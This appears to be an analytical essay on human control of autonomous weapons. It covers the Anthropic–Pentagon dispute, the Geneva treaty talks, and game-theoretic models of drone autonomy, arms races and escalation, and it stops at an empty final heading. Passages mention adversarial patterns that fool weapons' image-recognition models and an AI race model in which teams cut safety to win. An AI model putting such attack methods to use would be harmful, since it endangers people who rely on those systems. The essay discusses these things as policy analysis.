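The AI company Anthropic, which supplies models to the Pentagon's classified networks, clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons in early 2026. The Pentagon had decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against it in February and March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

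Missile defence gives the Pentagon only a weak argument against that position. Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person, but ships have had automatic defences for decades without Anthropic's models. The company's objection about reliability is also stronger for attacks on land than for missile defence, because software on land has to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

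The Pentagon's argument about dependence on suppliers is stronger. Ukrainian pilots lost drones in October when Starlink stopped working on fast-moving drones, and a commander would not want an AI company to be able to switch off a weapon similarly. The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. That would settle who decides on a weapon's use, but it wouldn't make the model more reliable.

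### Ukraine, Russia and Britain

Ukraine relies on practice rather than a directive like that of the United States. When CSIS studied Ukraine's drone war, the country's law and policy did not define an autonomous weapon, but its officers said people still decided whether to attack. Its defence ministry said the same in August 2026. The general laws of war still apply to Ukraine. But if a Ukrainian unit loads an area-search mission because jamming has made piloted flight impossible, there may be no formal requirement for someone senior to approve the change.

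More is known about Russia's conduct than about its rules. In May 2025, Russian forces were reportedly launching drones that selected targets without an operator's approval. In December 2024, Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, joined only by Belarus and North Korea. The White House memorandum claims that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This presumably refers to China and Russia, but it names neither and gives no example.

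Britain has replaced the 2017 text in which it said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions that the Financial Times had learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, but one third-hand sentence in a Russian outlet is not enough to establish a change in British policy.

### The talks in Geneva

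UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a text. In early September, American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers on each side, worked on the experts' draft behind closed doors for about 15 hours. They removed several of its safeguards, according to Fakti.bg, which cited a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

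One deleted provision, the safeguard that bore most directly on control after activation, would have required a person to check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. A drone searching beyond radio contact could not have met this requirement, because nobody could have seen the target it had found. A ship's gun with 2 seconds to fire at a missile could not have met it either, unless the word "certain" excluded missiles. The provision would therefore have restricted the weapons that jamming and the speed of combat encourage armed forces to buy.

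The diplomats also removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. This weakens the control a commander has before launch. If she limits a drone to one square kilometre and fifteen minutes but can't predict what it will attack there, she has decided very little. The human check is gone too, so the draft would require less both before launch and during the attack. The diplomats also cut a clause on ethical considerations.

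The American deletions are hard to reconcile with American policy. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to "function as anticipated" and requires reviewers to consider reliability, a term the June memorandum defines. The lawyers may have feared that other governments or courts would interpret such terms more strictly than the Pentagon does. A government can also waive or rewrite its own directive, as the United States is now doing, but it can't easily change an agreement with other countries.

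Governments returned to Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. They had to decide on a formal mandate for the talks and whether the talks could produce a binding treaty, Fakti.bg reported beforehand. The talks now have a two-year mandate. The draft is not a treaty, so it does not currently require governments to keep a person in contact with a weapon or forbid them to let a drone search without its operator.

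## Are human control and capability substitutes or complements?

Human control and military capability can be substitutes and complements at the same time. Control can reduce capability, because a weapon that waits for a person to choose a target may hit fewer targets than one that doesn't. But the person may also prevent mistakes, which makes each extra drone or kilometre of range more valuable. Whether a force gains by keeping a person in control depends mostly on how often the communications link fails before that person has chosen a target, and on how harmful a wrong hit would be.

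### Two exact meanings

Let h stand for the amount of human control over a weapon and c for its capability, such as the number of attacks it can make in an hour. Control and capability are substitutes in design if, with a given budget and technology, the highest c engineers can reach falls as h rises.

A separate question is what the two are worth together. Let E(h, c) be the weapon's effectiveness, counting the harm from its mistakes as well as the targets it destroys. Control and capability are complements in use if

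∂²E/∂h∂c > 0

This cross-partial derivative measures how the value of a little more capability changes as control increases. When it is positive, one more attack per hour is worth more to a force that supervises its attacks well than to one that doesn't.

A weapon can be in both situations. Suppose a drone that searches for its own targets hits a valid one in 50% of attacks and a wrong one in 10%, and each wrong hit costs as much as L valid hits are worth. A person who reviews the attacks stops a share h of the wrong ones. Then

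E = c × (0.50 − 0.10 × (1 − h) × L)

The cross-partial derivative is 0.10L, which is positive whenever mistakes cause any loss. But review takes time. If the force can make 20 attacks an hour without review and 10 with full review, so that c = 20 − 10h, more control also reduces capability.

When L is 3, the force gains the equivalent of 4 valid hits an hour without review and 5 with a full review. It does best, at about 5.3, with a partial review that stops two-thirds of the wrong hits. When L is 1, it gains 8 without review and only 5 with a full review, so it should drop the review. Control and capability are still complements in use, but the review now does more harm than good. Showing that human judgment makes a weapon more valuable is therefore not enough to show that a person should approve each attack.

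The answer also depends on the capability. Human review complements speed and numbers. In this formula, a higher rate of attack makes review more valuable because there are more mistakes to stop. But review is a substitute for accuracy, so better recognition software makes it less valuable. If the software's wrong hits fall from 10% to 1%, the reviewer has a tenth as many to catch.

### When area search beats target lock

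Jamming adds a different cost, because it can remove the operator before she has chosen anything. Assume that a target-lock weapon hits a valid target 55% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, as long as the operator can lock on. An area-search weapon hits a valid target 50% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, with or without a link. The link fails before lock-on with probability r, and the target-lock weapon then does nothing. Area search is the better weapon when

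0.50 − 0.10L > (1 − r) × (0.55 − 0.02L)

| Cost of a wrong hit, in valid hits (L) | Value of an area-search launch | Value of a target-lock launch if the link holds | Area search is better when r is above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | Never |

Only failures that happen before the drone can lock on count toward r. A jammer that cuts the link 316 m from the truck adds nothing if the drone can lock on from 1,000 m, but a belt of jammers that breaks the link 20 km out can add a great deal. Jajcay's team lost 31% of its sorties to jamming, counting both early and late failures, so jamming at that rate would add at most about 0.31 to r. With these invented hit rates, an increase of 0.31 would favour area search if a wrong hit cancelled out one valid hit, but not if it cancelled out three.

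When L is 5, the harm from the area-search weapon's wrong hits cancels out the value of its valid ones, so its net value is zero. More jamming can't make it the better choice, because a drone that does nothing is also worth zero. An area-search weapon is worth launching only if L is below the ratio of its valid hits to its wrong ones, which here is 0.50 to 0.10, or 5.

L varies with what the weapon hits by mistake. If a drone dives into a burnt-out truck, the result is no worse than a miss, so L is close to zero. If it hits a friendly ambulance, L may be far above 5. The law of war also doesn't let a commander offset attacks on civilians with attacks on trucks, so a low L would not make an attack on civilians lawful.

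A drone could also combine the two weapons, using target lock while the operator is in contact and starting an area search if she loses contact before locking on. With L at 3 and r at 0.3, this drone is worth about 0.40 per launch, against 0.34 for target lock alone and 0.20 for area search alone. Target lock is better than area search in every attack where the link holds, so the force has no reason to give up its operator. It only has to decide whether to allow the fallback search, which the US directive would treat as autonomous. In this example the fallback is worth allowing only if L is below 5, however often jamming triggers it.

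### The case that control costs capability

In *Letting Go of the Loop*, Heins (2018), a US Air Force major writing at the Naval War College, argued that human control and capability are substitutes. He argued that a control channel lets an enemy track, jam or hack a weapon, and he considered a requirement for live supervision incompatible with a war in which both sides attack each other's signals.

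Heins also thought that large numbers of drones would make human control impossible. In January 2018, rebels attacked two Russian bases in Syria with 13 armed drones. Russia stopped the attack, but three drones exploded when they hit the ground. At the same rate, he calculated, 300 drones out of 1,300 would explode. No operator could study the pictures from that many drones in time. But an air base doesn't move, so planners can choose the aim points beforehand. A large swarm needs to select its own targets only if nobody knows where the targets are.

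Human control can also reduce capability because it takes time. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that the side that completes its attacks faster can end a war sooner, with fewer casualties on both sides. The clearest example of control reducing capability is a ship's crew with 2 seconds to stop a missile, because they couldn't fire in time if someone had to approve the shot.

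This case is weaker than it looks because it includes the attacks that control prevents but mostly leaves out the mistakes it prevents. It also tends to treat live control as a continuous two-way link. Heins himself suggests a less demanding kind, a passive antenna that listens for an abort code. A receiver that never transmits doesn't give away the drone's position, and a short code needs much less data than video. An enemy could still jam it, but the drone would then be no less effective than one without a receiver. An enemy who stole the code could call off the attack, so the receiver would need good encryption. Even so, this form of live control reduces capability very little.

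Some of Deptula's evidence supports the view that human control and capability are complements. When he commanded the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military put air-defence weapons next to places that the law of war protects. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and destroy only what they hit. Such bombs are useless unless they land almost exactly on target, so his idea depended on precise guidance. His idea also made the guidance more useful, because aircraft could now use it near protected sites. Because he made this choice before the aircraft took off, his control did not delay them over the target.

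### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use economics to generalise the case for complements. They separate prediction from judgment. Prediction uses available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a shape on a screen is a tank. Judgment determines what the possible outcomes are worth, for example by setting a mission's objectives and rules of engagement. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, and that a force that makes more predictions needs more judgment to use them, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

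*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents a formal model of this relationship. A person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. She doesn't know the risky action's payoff in each state beforehand, and working it out takes effort. Agrawal and colleagues call that effort judgment.

To apply the model to a weapon, suppose an unidentified vehicle is equally likely to be a truck or a bus. The truck might carry shells or flour, and the bus might carry soldiers or villagers. For each type, an attack has a 60% chance of being right, which gains 1, and a 40% chance of being wrong, which loses 3. Holding fire gains 0.

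Without any help, the force should hold fire, because attacking would lose 0.6 on average. Software that distinguishes trucks from buses doesn't change this, since both types are still too risky to attack. If an intelligence officer works out what each type is carrying that day, but nobody can tell which type this vehicle is, she would attack only if both types were worth attacking. That is true 36% of the time, for an average gain of 0.36. With the software as well, she can attack whenever this vehicle's type is worth attacking, for an average gain of 0.6. The software adds nothing without her judgment and 0.24 with it, so the two are complements.

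The result depends on how difficult the judgment is. If the officer needs an hour to find out what the trucks are carrying and the vehicle leaves in ten minutes, she adds nothing, and the software is worthless again. Agrawal and colleagues likewise conclude that prediction and judgment are complements only if judgment isn't too difficult.

The argument also doesn't show that anyone must be present at the attack. If the officer can learn in the morning that today's trucks carry shells and the buses carry villagers, she can program a drone to attack trucks all day. One judgment then covers every attack, and the force gets the full 0.6 without a link to the drone. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this, writing that when people can define precisely when to take each action, the result can be automation, with more decisions concentrated at the top of the organisation.

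They expect this to be rare in combat. They sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how easy the judgment is to define. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines do well at it. Strategy has neither, so people do better. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, they warn of "automation risk", such as targeting error. An area search for military trucks fits that description, because the order is simple but the information about the targets is poor.

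The enemy can make the data worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that opponents of a force with good AI will change the problem, for instance by presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. Deptula's pilots faced something similar when the Iraqi military moved its air defences next to protected sites. A simple rule could have allowed attacks on every air-defence weapon regardless of what was nearby, or forbidden attacks near protected sites and left the weapons alone, but it took an officer to find a third option.

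However, a skill can become more valuable without becoming more available. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) name good data and clear judgment as the complements of machine learning, and concede that both may be lacking in war. The strike on the school in Minab fits this warning. Faster targeting made it more valuable to check each site carefully, but nobody checked the school properly.

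### Weapons that commanders may not trust

Heins argues for removing live control, but he also gives a reason to see control and capability as complements. He writes that no weapon can succeed unless its users are confident that it will be effective and controllable. A drone's range and speed are worth nothing if a commander won't use it because she can't tell what it will hit. Reliability therefore raises the value of a weapon's other capabilities.

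*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, cites Anthony Pfaff, who directs the college's Strategic Studies Institute. Pfaff thinks explainable AI makes a system easier to trust by helping people judge how accurate and risky it is.

The argument is plausible, but neither Heins nor Deveraux supports it with an example of a commander who refused an unpredictable weapon. The captain of USS Stark comes close, since he distrusted his ship's gun enough to give up its automatic mode. Other commanders have tolerated a great deal of unpredictability. Russia, for example, kept launching drones at Kyiv after jamming had disrupted their guidance.

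A weapon can be predictable without live human control. Engineers can test it thousands of times, and commanders can limit where it operates. A tired operator with a flickering picture may be harder to predict than a weapon tested or limited in this way. The need for predictability therefore supports testing and limits on where weapons operate more than a permanent link to an operator.

Heins draws a similar conclusion. He compares an autonomous weapon to a junior officer under mission command, where a commander explains her intent and trusts subordinates to act on it when they can't reach her. He thinks weapons could earn this trust through training, and considers it an advantage that engineers can correct every copy at once.

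The comparison leaves out two differences. First, a lieutenant who understands why he is to take a bridge can see that the order no longer makes sense if the enemy has left. A drone ordered to attack trucks can't make that judgment because it doesn't understand the purpose of the attack. Second, drones with the same software make the same mistakes. If 100 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a decoy, about five will misread it. If 100 drones with the same software and the same view have a 5% chance, the average is also five, but there is a 5% chance that all of them will misread it and a 95% chance that none will.

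### Autonomy where its errors are worst

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the five-second rule, goes further, arguing that an autonomous weapon's errors do the most damage in the same conditions that make it attractive. ARI accepts that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or time is short. But nobody can stop a mistake when communications fail, and operators approve what they haven't checked when time is short.

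Enemy action strengthens the connection. ARI describes research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made image software classify it as a speed-limit sign. An army that can jam drones can probably also disguise its trucks and build decoys. The break-even example treated the chance of losing the link and the rate of wrong hits as independent. With L at 2, a rise in r from 0.3 to 0.6 would make area search the better weapon, worth 0.30 against 0.20 for target lock. If the enemy also doubles the rate of wrong hits to 20%, area search is worth only 0.10, less than target lock. An attacker who buys area search in response to jamming may be choosing software that the enemy is already prepared to fool.

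Missile defence is the main exception, because a sea-skimming missile is easy to recognise even when time is short. This supports ARI's exemption for time-critical defences.

Its comparison is also incomplete for attacks on land. The example assumed that a force without a link makes no attack, but that force might fire unguided artillery at the wood where it thinks the trucks are parked. Deptula compares autonomous weapons with unguided fire and expects them to do less damage. He may be right about a wood that a commander would have shelled anyway. But if cheap drones lead her to attack ten woods she would otherwise have left alone, the total number of mistakes can rise.

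### Live control as the substitute, advance control as the complement

One way to reconcile these arguments is to treat live control as a substitute for capability and advance control as a complement to it. A weapon that relies on live control becomes less capable when its link is jammed or there is little time to act. Limits that people set before launch need no link, and they make the weapon more useful.

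Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop if the observer starts following the process early enough. He wants the Pentagon to focus less on what an operator can do after activation and more on training and certifying the people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons, settling what a commander must do before using one, restricting targets and situations, and investigating attacks that go wrong. These are sensible measures, and the directive covers use in much less detail than development. But if designing and assigning a weapon always counts as control, then an army controls a mine that a farmer steps on ten years after the war, so control has to be judged by the quality of the restrictions rather than by whether a person was involved at some point.

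The proposal works best for missile defence, where a ship that waits for approval can lose its only shot and the officer's settings make automatic fire usable near other traffic. Even here, limits set in advance can weaken the defence, since a minimum speed of 500 knots, for example, would let a slower missile through.

Target lock doesn't fit the proposal well. Before lock-on, live control complements capability because the guidance is useless until the operator has found the truck on live video and marked it. After lock-on, her ability to call off the attack doesn't reduce capability while the link holds, but a rule that the drone must abort whenever the link fails would. If the link failed between lock-on and impact in 40% of attacks, that rule would cut the rate of valid hits from 55% to 33%.

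Advance control can make area search more useful by reducing wrong hits, but it can also reduce valid hits. In the earlier case, where one wrong hit cancels out five valid hits, area search is worth nothing. If the commander moves the search to a smaller zone that civilians have left, valid hits might fall from 50% to 40% and wrong hits from 10% to 1%. Each launch would then be worth 0.35, even with a fifth fewer valid hits, and area search would beat target lock when r is above about 0.22. If she shrank the zone to a single empty field, the weapon would make no hits of either kind and would again be worth nothing.

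The proposal is therefore a fair first approximation, but it distinguishes the two kinds of control incorrectly. Both live and advance control can prevent mistakes, and both can reduce the number of hits. The loss of hits is large when the weapon has to wait for live control, or when limits set in advance exclude too many real targets.

### Wood's defence of weapons without live oversight

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can watch or recall. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the room's temperature without approving each change, and if she forgets that a sick visitor needs a warmer room, she is at fault. He adds that requiring live control over every attack would prohibit missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

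Wood's main military example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, microphones and sensors for ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when tanks are moving but farmers aren't working. She can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Suppose each of two sensors accepts 80% of tanks and 20% of bulldozers, and their errors are independent. Together they accept 64% of tanks and 4% of bulldozers. That is a good tradeoff, but Wood notes that a tank may cause little vibration on soft ground, so requiring every sensor to agree could stop the weapon from attacking at all.

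Wood also explains why a person with a live link to a weapon may have little control over it. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. A soldier who knows a weapon's faults and orders it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square has made a decision. An analyst who approves whatever a computer recommends may not have made one, even though nothing happens without her approval. On this view, the soldier can have more control without a link to the weapon than the analyst has with a perfect one.

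Wood's argument refutes the claim that a weapon is out of control as soon as its link fails, but it doesn't show that using such a weapon is acceptable. He counts a soldier who fires blindly into the air as being in control of his gun, though criminally negligent. By that standard, a commander can be in control of a very bad attack, and Wood says he isn't making a positive case for these weapons. He also assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand the weapon, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

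### A civilian or a surrender after the link is lost

Advance control is hardest to defend when the situation changes after launch. In the attack on the truck, a family might have walked out of the trees during the last twenty seconds. Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that no weapon gives its user full control over the outcome.

That reply depends on the length of the gap. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that some arrive is about 0.6% during a drone's twenty-second final approach, 1.7% during an artillery shell's one-minute flight, and 22% during a fifteen-minute area search. If armies may fire artillery under these conditions, it is hard to reject target lock because of this risk, but the long search is much riskier. Wood accepts that commanders need to take more precautions as the time and distance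 between launch and impact grow. In this example, the commander could reduce the risk to that of the shell by shortening the search to one minute, but the weapon would find fewer targets.

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator who has lost the link to the weapon can't see either. It would be perverse if a force could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that keeps it from seeing. A more reasonable reading is that the commander must allow for the lost chance to cancel when she decides whether to launch. Wood is right that the law places its duties on people and doesn't expect a weapon to reason. But that makes the commander's choice of weapon more important, because by making it she gives up the ability to cancel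 the attack.

Surrender is even harder to plan for. The same treaty forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered. A commander can lower the risk to civilians by choosing an empty zone or a quiet hour, but neither precaution protects a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, because he is one of the people she expected to find there. She cannot know in advance which soldiers will surrender, or when.

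Limiting the weapon to vehicles reduces the problem but doesn't end it, because a tank's crew may climb out with their hands up and stand beside it. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but an enemy could then protect a position with a row of mannequins. A second drone with a working link could watch the area and send an abort code to the passive receiver that Heins suggested. This would require an observer and a small radio, and would keep some live control only where the code gets through the jamming. When the weapon is out of contact and its targets are people on foot, control exercised in advance can't replace someone who can see a surrender and stop the attack.

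## Does one side's autonomy force the other side to follow?

One side's autonomy forces the other to follow only if falling behind would do more harm than the accidents autonomy would bring, and if there is no cheaper response. Ships facing fast missiles come close to meeting both conditions. An army facing autonomous drones can often respond with nets, guns and decoys instead. Nuclear-armed states may have only minutes to react to an attack, yet several of them say that people will still decide whether to launch.

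### A game between two forces

Autonomy is a strategic complement between rivals if one side's use of it raises the other side's gain from using it too. (The complements in the previous section were features of a single force.) If a is a force's own autonomy, b is its rival's and U(a, b) is the force's payoff, the condition is

∂²U/∂a∂b > 0

In the simplest game, each of two forces either keeps live control of its attack drones or removes it. The table shows one force's payoffs on an invented scale, and the other force's payoffs are the same.

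| | Rival keeps live control | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep live control | 10 | 2 |
| Remove live control | 12 | 6 |

If the rival keeps live control, a force gains 2 by removing its own, because its drones attack faster and jamming no longer stops them. If the rival has already removed live control, the force gains 4 by doing the same, because it would otherwise lose badly. The gain rises from 2 to 4, so autonomy is a strategic complement. Each force also does better by removing live control whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both forces remove it and get 6 each, although they would get 10 each if both kept it.

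These payoffs already allow for some accidents. In the next table, a force that removes live control loses a few more points to accidents.

| Extra cost of accidents | Gain from removing control if the rival keeps it | Gain if the rival has removed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Both remove it |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Each does best by matching the other |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | Both keep it |

Both forces can keep live control if the extra cost is 3, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. If it is 5, neither has a reason to remove live control, even if its rival does.

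A cheap link that nobody could jam would change a different payoff. If it let a force with live control fight an autonomous rival on nearly equal terms, the 2 in the first table might rise to 7. That force would then lose a point by giving up live control too, so it would keep it. The rival would still gain by removing its own live control, unless the link also reduced the payoff for being the only autonomous side from 12 to below 10.

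### The claim that nobody has a choice

Heins expects a weaker adversary to automate killing so that it can act before American forces react. He argues that the United States "would have no choice" but to automate too, or it would risk losing. When Robert Work was US deputy secretary of defense, he asked how the country should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad."

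Both men assume the force that keeps live control does very badly, as in the top right of the first table. Work's last phrase is a reason to doubt that. Drones that decide fast but badly waste warheads on decoys and may hit their own side's vehicles. A force facing such drones might gain more by building decoys than by copying the drones.

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes Work and describes the problem as a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to become safer makes others less safe. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" because military spending on AI was too small to fit the usual definition. One estimate, now old, put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. But he argues that rivals can end up worse off without spending much if they make war itself worse. His example is poison gas in the First World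 War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French research. The gas increased suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) call fully automated systems inevitable, "barring regulation by treaty". They thus concede that governments could change the incentives, though the Geneva talks have so far produced only a weakened draft.

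A treaty would be hard to verify. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical, and that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software. A government could change the setting minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer propose tamper-resistant recorders that store communications between the weapon and its operator, so investigators could examine a suspicious attack afterwards. These records would help most in the case described in the middle row of the second table, where each side is willing to keep live control but fears that the other won't.

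Forces also act on their estimates of the payoffs, which may be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. In the game, suppose accidents really take away 5 points more than either force believes. Both remove live control and get 1 each, when they could have had 10. The pressure to follow is thus most dangerous early on, before anyone has seen many accidents.

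### Jamming and its countermeasures

Jamming fits this game less well because the attacker chooses a drone while the defender chooses a defence. The defender's best answer to autonomous drones may be to buy fewer jammers and more decoys, which requires no autonomy. The hit rates in this table are invented, based on the assumption that an operator can usually recognise a decoy but software often can't.

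| | Defender relies on jammers | Defender relies on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled drone | 20% | 50% |
| Autonomous drone | 50% | 30% |

The attacker does better with autonomous drones when the defender uses jammers. The defender then switches to decoys, which makes human operators valuable again. Once the attacker returns to human operators, the defender does better with jammers, so no single pair of choices is stable. The two sides could settle on a mixture in which 40% of the drones use radio and the defender uses jammers at 40% of its positions, so that 38% of attacks hit. Neither side could then do better by changing its share.

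Jamming therefore stays useful after autonomous drones appear. If the defender switched off every jammer, the attacker would go back to radio control and hit its targets half the time.

A drone that does fairly well against both defences would stop this cycle for a while. Suppose the operator rejects the decoys and then uses target lock, so that the drone hits 45% of the time against either defence. The attacker would send only this drone, since 45% beats the 38% from the mixture. Fibre-optic drones have a similar advantage, which helps explain why both armies in Ukraine bought so many of them. With either drone, a person can still choose the target, though jamming at distances beyond a cable's reach still favours area search.

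In 2017 Altmann and Sauer thought it was unclear how the contest between drones and countermeasures would develop. They expected defenders to use jammers, lasers and microwaves, and suggested that nets, fences or trained hunting birds might work against both remotely controlled and autonomous drones. A defender can also interfere with a drone's sensors, for instance by hiding the target in smoke. Removing the operator gives an attacker no advantage against a net, and smoke may hide the target from software as well as from a human operator.

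An enemy can also attack the software. Feldman and colleagues note that developers can save money by adapting a publicly available image-recognition model for a weapon, but that an enemy can download the same model and search for patterns that fool it. Adapting a model usually changes only a small part of it, so many of the weaknesses would remain. The researchers expect the search for such weaknesses to become a permanent part of military strategy. If they are right, the cycle will continue after weapons stop depending on a radio link, with painted patterns and retrained software replacing jammers and new frequencies.

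Large numbers of drones put more direct pressure on the other side to automate. Altmann and Sauer expected attackers to send more drones than defences could handle. A defender with too few gunners to stop such an attack has a strong reason to automate its interceptors. Automated attack and automated defence are strategic complements here, because a larger automated attack makes automated defence more valuable. But the defender can automate its interceptors without letting its strike drones choose trucks as targets.

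### Skipping tests to be first

A force that expects its rival to automate soon may also use its own weapons before they are ready. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety and cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, as an example of rushed testing. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the missed tests, so armed forces can evidently cut testing even without an arms race.

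*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

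Take two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by d. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the other team must cut its own safety to s − d. It prefers this to losing if

s − d > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as s > d/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of d/e and no more. With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. A lead of only 0.1 with complete hostility makes a disaster 90% likely.

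The assumption that the two sides are hostile fits armies at war. The assumption of a single prize for coming first fits them badly, because an army that introduces a new drone has an advantage only until the enemy copies or counters it. The assumption of a shared disaster fits an accidental escalation that harms both sides, but not a drone that hits a friendly truck, because most of the harm then falls on the side that skipped the tests, which gives that side a reason to be careful.

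A simpler model suits drones better. Assume that new software will be useful for W months before the enemy finds a countermeasure, that testing takes three of those months, and that it raises the hit rate from 40% to 60%. If the force launches the same number of drones each month, testing gives more hits when

0.60 × (W − 3) > 0.40 × W

Testing is the better choice when W is more than nine months. On a front where drones and jammers change within months, a force can gain by skipping the tests even if it doesn't care about being first. The rival's speed matters here because it leaves less time for tested software to make up for the delay. Counting mistakes strengthens the case for testing. If wrong hits lower the monthly value of the untested software to 0.20 and of the tested software to 0.50, testing is the better choice when W is more than five months.

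### Escalation at machine speed

Two automated forces could also turn a small clash into a large one before anyone can intervene. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones deployed close together during a crisis, whose software must react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second. If one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, its drones may fire and the other swarm may fire back. Neither government could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

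They compare it to trading algorithms, which helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices on 6 May 2010, and to two booksellers whose pricing programs drove a biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. Such a spiral can happen even when every program works as designed. If one program always sets its price 30% above its competitor's and the competitor then matches it, a $50 book passes $20 million after 50 rounds.

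The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose one side's software answers each shot with k shots and the other side's software answers each with m. Every full round then multiplies the number of shots by k × m. If k and m are both 1.5, six rounds turn one mistaken shot into about 130, which takes a minute at ten seconds a round. If k × m is below 1, the exchange dies out.

One side can therefore stop the spiral without the other's agreement. If it fires at most one shot for every two it receives, and the enemy fires 1.5 for each one it receives, k × m falls to 0.75. But it then fires back less than it receives, which its commander may regret if the attack was deliberate.

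Stock exchanges handle a similar problem with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre, who warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military circuit breaker, software that would automatically restrict AI-driven operations when the fighting passes a set intensity. An enemy who learned the threshold could push the fighting past it on purpose and then attack the restricted force. Limiting the rate of return fire is less vulnerable to this tactic than a complete halt, because the force can still partly defend itself.

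Travel time also limits how fast a war can spread. Even if software decides in milliseconds, an FPV drone needs almost seven minutes to fly 10 km. Escalation within a minute is plausible for cyberattacks or for swarms already close together, but much less so for armies 50 km apart.

Direct evidence is scarce. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automatic air defences since at least the 1980s but have not widely used the automatic modes in conflict. Two large automated forces have therefore had little opportunity to start a flash war, so the absence of one so far is only mildly reassuring.

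Fear of escalation might also make leaders more cautious. Horowitz pointed out in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring faster defeat as well as faster victory, which should discourage a leader from starting a war he isn't sure of winning. Altmann and Sauer expect the opposite, arguing that the side that attacks first has an advantage because swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to stop. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes war politically easier and small conflicts between equals more likely, and that any of these conflicts could grow. Deterrence can restrain a leader who is considering an attack, but it can't prevent an exchange that begins with a false alarm, such as a glint of sunlight mistaken for an attack.

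Altmann and Sauer accept that the spiral needs autonomous weapons on both sides, which weakens the case for following a rival that adopts them. In the two-by-two game, the risk of a spiral lowers the payoff of 6 that each force gets when both remove live control. If that payoff fell below 2, a force would do better to keep its operators and accept the disadvantage.

### Nuclear command as a test

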